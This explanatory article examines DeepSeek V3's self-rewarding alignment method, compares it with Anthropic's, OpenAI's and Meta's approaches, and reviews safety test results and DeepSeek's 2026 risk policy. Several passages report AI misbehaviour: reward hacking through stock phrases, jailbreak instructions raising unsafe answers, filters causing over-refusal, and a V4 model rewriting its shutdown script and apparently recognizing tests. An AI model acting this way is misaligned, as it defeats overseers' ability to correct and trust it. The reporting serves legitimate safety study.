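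At least part of the work on the released R1 came after V3 was finished, since DeepSeek used the finished V3 to prepare R1's starter set. R1-Zero needed only V3-Base, so it could have been trained earlier. The training times don't show whether it was. On 512 chips, R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 another 80, less than twelve days in all, so both could have been trained in the 25 days between the releases of V3 and R1.

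## V3 as its own judge, compared with Western alignment practice

Besides fixed rules and a trained reward model, V3's reinforcement learning used V3 itself as a source of feedback for open-ended questions. DeepSeek calls this method self-rewarding.

### How self-rewarding works

Suppose a user asks for a short speech for a colleague's retirement, and V3 writes two versions. In a new prompt, DeepSeek gives V3 the request and both speeches and asks which is better. Language models choose their words partly at random, and V3 may judge the same pair differently a second time, so DeepSeek collects several judgements and counts them as votes. If the first speech gets five of six votes, training makes V3 more likely to write speeches like it.

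DeepSeek adds that "additional constitutional inputs" can steer V3 in "the constitutional direction". These inputs are probably written principles in the judging prompt, such as an instruction to prefer the speech that would not embarrass the colleague.

V3's technical report devotes little more than a paragraph to this. It does not include the judging prompt or the number of votes DeepSeek collected during training. V3 may have compared answers in pairs, as with the speeches, or scored them one at a time. The judge may have been a frozen copy of V3 or may have changed as the model trained. The trained reward model also covered creative writing, and DeepSeek does not explain how it combined that model's scores with V3's votes.

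Eleven months earlier, researchers at Meta and New York University had published a much fuller account of the same idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). They had a version of Llama 2 70B write four answers to each request and score each out of five. Their scoring prompt, which they print in full, awards points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. They averaged three scores per answer and trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9 percent to 15.4 after one round and 20.4 after a second. The model also became a better judge, agreeing more often with human rankings. But it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that it was mainly making better use of what it already knew. This result fits DeepSeek's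 choice to reward mathematics by rules and keep self-rewarding for other questions.

### How good a judge V3 is

DeepSeek tested V3's judgement on RewardBench. For each item, the model has to pick the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, one judgement | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
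| V3, six votes | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.4 | 79.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |

With six votes, V3 scored slightly higher than the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek reports no voting results for Claude, which might also have improved with voting.

Voting helped much less than it would have if V3's mistakes were random. Suppose each judgement is right 87 percent of the time, and a mistake in one tells you nothing about the next. A majority of five votes is then right with probability

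10 × 0.87³ × 0.13² + 5 × 0.87⁴ × 0.13 + 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.98

A sixth vote doesn't change this if a coin toss settles ties. Independent votes would have removed about six sevenths of V3's errors, but its six votes reached only 89.6, removing a fifth of them. Most of V3's wrong judgements must therefore recur when it judges the same pair again. For example, if V3 prefers a padded retirement speech nine times in ten, that speech will win nearly every majority vote.

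The recurring errors also matter most for training. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of answers, but a consistent preference for padding keeps pushing the model toward padded answers.

### Did it improve V3's answers?

DeepSeek says self-rewarding had "notable alignment effects" and significantly improved V3's results in subjective evaluations. It does not report results for a version of V3 trained without this method, so readers can't separate the method's effect from those of the base model, the fine-tuning data or the reward model.

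The finished V3 scored well on open-ended questions. It scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0, 18 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Arena-Hard, which has more complex requests, including programming and debugging, the two were nearly tied, with V3 at 85.5 and Sonnet at 85.2.

GPT-4 Turbo judged both tests, so these scores raise the same doubt as R1's later jump on AlpacaEval. If V3 and GPT-4 Turbo both favor confident, neatly formatted answers, training on V3's votes could raise the scores without making the answers better for users. The AlpacaEval score adjusts for length because models often favor longer answers, but the two models may share other biases. A better test would have people compare answers from two copies of V3, only one of which had been trained on the votes.

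### Anthropic's Constitutional AI

DeepSeek describes self-rewarding as "the constitutional AI approach", after a method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed at Anthropic. That method trains a model to be harmless as follows:

1. **Revision.** A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that try to draw out harmful replies. It criticizes its own answer in light of a principle picked at random from a list of 16, then rewrites the answer. It does this four times.
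2. **Fine-tuning.** A pretrained model learns to reproduce the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
3. **Judging.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model picks the less harmful one, guided by a principle from a second list of 16.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** Anthropic trains a reward model on 182,831 of these AI judgements and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, then uses its scores as the reward.

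DeepSeek's method resembles the judging step in Anthropic's, but V3's technical report does not mention revising harmful answers. The judge and the model being trained were both V3, or versions of it. The aims also differ. Anthropic used AI judgements only for harmlessness and human judgements for helpfulness, while DeepSeek used V3's votes for open-ended questions in general and does not mention harm when describing them.

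The biggest difference is that Anthropic published its principles. One is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research. A reader may well find this one vague, but can at least see it and object. DeepSeek names no principle for V3, so readers can't tell what "the constitutional direction" is.

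Anthropic also had crowdworkers compare the resulting models in conversation. They found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback alone. Too much training made the models preachy, and they began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies. This is reward hacking of the kind DeepSeek later saw with R1. Anthropic, too, saw only a small improvement when it averaged a model's judgements over five chains of thought.

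### The safety standard in DeepSeek's R1 service

The closest published text to a constitution for V3 is an 11-point safety standard in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek uses it in a filter on its own R1 service. When a user's question contains a term from a list of sensitive words, V3 receives the conversation and the standard, writes an analysis, and lists any points the answer violates. The service may then withdraw the answer.

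Much of the standard would be familiar to an American company. It forbids the assistant to help with weapons, drugs or fraud, to invent medical advice, or to promise actions it cannot perform. Other points are more particular to DeepSeek. Answers must comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations" and must not predict earthquakes or stock market crashes within the next six months, because such predictions could alarm the public.

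DeepSeek does not say that it used this or any similar standard when V3 judged answers during training. The filter also runs on DeepSeek's servers, so it does not affect copies of the model that people download and run themselves.

### OpenAI, Meta and Ai2

In 2024, OpenAI published two methods that also use a model to judge answers but give it much more specific instructions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, argue that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge too much discretion. They break a written policy into yes-or-no statements, for example that a refusal contains a short apology or criticizes the user. A grader model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the reward model's score. Despite the similar name, DeepSeek's rule-based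 rewards use fixed checks and no grader model.

Mu and colleagues observed that language models answer these narrow questions more accurately than they rate a whole answer against a long policy. The researchers labeled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for training on human safety judgements. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so training on the human judgements lowered the overall score, mainly because the model refused too many harmless requests.

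The other method is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI announced six days before V3's release. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the company's o-series reasoning models the text of its safety specifications and training them to reason about those rules before answering. A judge model scores the answers against the specification, according to BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. The trained model therefore learns the rules directly, whereas in DeepSeek's method, as far as DeepSeek describes it, the principles guide the judging and the model has to learn them from the rewards.

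| Method | Source of feedback | Written rules | Human labels | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3's self-rewarding | V3's votes | Unpublished "constitutional inputs" | None mentioned | None in V3's report |
| Constitutional AI | A separate model | Two published lists of 16 principles | For helpfulness only | Comparisons by crowdworkers |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | A grader and a reward model | Detailed policies | 518 answers, plus rankings for helpfulness | Safety and over-refusal |
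| Deliberative alignment | A judge model | Safety specifications | A model replaces human scorers | Adherence to OpenAI's policies |

Other American recipes of 2024 had more in common with the rest of V3's post-training. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, outline those of Meta's Llama 3 and of Tülu 3, a model from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. In each of six rounds, Llama 3 wrote several answers to each prompt and a reward model selected among them. Meta then trained Llama 3 on the selected answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. DeepSeek also used this selection method, called rejection sampling, to build V3's fine-tuning data. Unlike DeepSeek, Meta did not use reinforcement learning on freshly written answers.

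Training for Ai2's Tülu 3, released a month before V3, ended with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Ai2 called this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and DeepSeek did essentially the same for mathematics and code in V3. By the end of 2024, Chinese and American developers were using much the same tools. V3 differs from the OpenAI and Anthropic work mainly in how little DeepSeek revealed about the values it was training toward.

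### How safe V3's answers were

The post-training part of V3's technical report contains no test of V3's own safety. The safety column of RewardBench measures whether V3 can recognize the better of two answers, and a model may do that well and still write a harmful answer when asked.

DeepSeek later published a test of V3's behavior in the R1 paper. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk, from discrimination to cybercrime, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o sorted the answers into unsafe answers, refusals, and safe answers that engaged with the question and warned of the risks. The figures are percentages, and the last column is 100 minus the first two.

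| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 74.3 |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 69.3 |
| R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 |

Without its filter, V3 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o but more than Claude. The filter cut V3's unsafe answers by more than two thirds, but it tripled refusals and blocked some safe answers too. For every five unsafe answers it removed, the number of safe ones fell by about two. The results for other companies' models include any filters those companies apply, so Claude is best compared with V3 with its filter. Claude gave twice as many unsafe answers as the filtered V3, but also far more safe ones.

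The results don't look slanted in DeepSeek's favor, even though DeepSeek wrote the questions, ran the test and chose the judge. R1 has the highest share of unsafe answers in the table, and GPT-4o, the judge, rated its own answers poorly. DeepSeek also compared a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones and found more than 95 percent agreement.

R1's result is surprising because DeepSeek had trained it with a dedicated safety reward model, built from 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. V3 did better, though its report mentions no such model. The gap grew much wider when DeepSeek added instructions meant to defeat the models' safety training, which raised unsafe answers to 36.4 percent for V3 and 85.9 percent for R1, compared with 26.2 percent for Claude. With the filter, V3's figure was 2.3 percent.

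V3 looks better on established tests. Across six public safety benchmarks it averaged 91.5 without the filter and 96.3 with it, against 94.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its one weak score was 67.0 on HarmBench. R1 also did badly there, and DeepSeek blamed requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics.

### DeepSeek's later judges

DeepSeek kept developing the idea of a model as judge. For R1's helpfulness reward model, it had V3 judge each pair of answers four times, changing their order at random. This was a sensible precaution, since plain voting can't correct for a judge that consistently favors whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

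*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own principles for each question before scoring the answers. Simply asking GPT-4o to write principles did not help. It scored 76.1 on RewardBench's hard chat questions without them and 75.9 with them. Its score rose to 77.8 when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct judgements, so they trained a 27-billion-parameter judge to write better ones. That judge scored 86.0 on RewardBench, 88.5 with 32 votes, and 90.4 when a second model discarded its weaker judgements. Averaged over four benchmarks, going from one vote to eight added 2.7 points, but the next 24 votes added only 0.4, as one would expect if most of the remaining errors recur from one vote to the next.

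*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) describes a judge that scores general requests using a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops reward models that output only a number. The model being trained also serves as the judge, using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of human annotations and makes the scoring very robust. Of these systems, V4's is the closest to V3's self-rewarding, and it carries the same risk. If the model wrongly treats padding as a mark of a good speech, it will both write padded speeches and reward them.

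### Outside testing and DeepSeek's 2026 policy

DeepSeek now discloses more about safety than it did with V3. In November 2026 it received an outside evaluation of a newer V4 model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but it agreed the fee in advance and had no say in the tests or the findings.

Concordia AI found the model less capable of dangerous tasks than the strongest open and closed models, and much safer than its predecessor. As with V3, its safety depended heavily on filters outside the model. In tests of whether it would accept being shut down, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. It often seemed to recognize this kind of test, so its behavior in real use could differ. Under deliberate attack, its safety scores fell by roughly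 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points.

DeepSeek followed with a risk policy in December. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will sort its models into three tiers by comparing them with existing ones in areas such as cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. It can release the weights of a model that falls below the strongest open model. A model that matches or exceeds that level needs further analysis and approval, and DeepSeek will not publish the weights of a top-tier model without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

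If DeepSeek plans to release a model openly, the policy also requires it to test the model without the safeguards of its online service. By that reasoning, the relevant rate of unsafe answers for V3's downloadable weights is the 17.6 percent measured without DeepSeek's filter, not the 5.3 percent measured with it.
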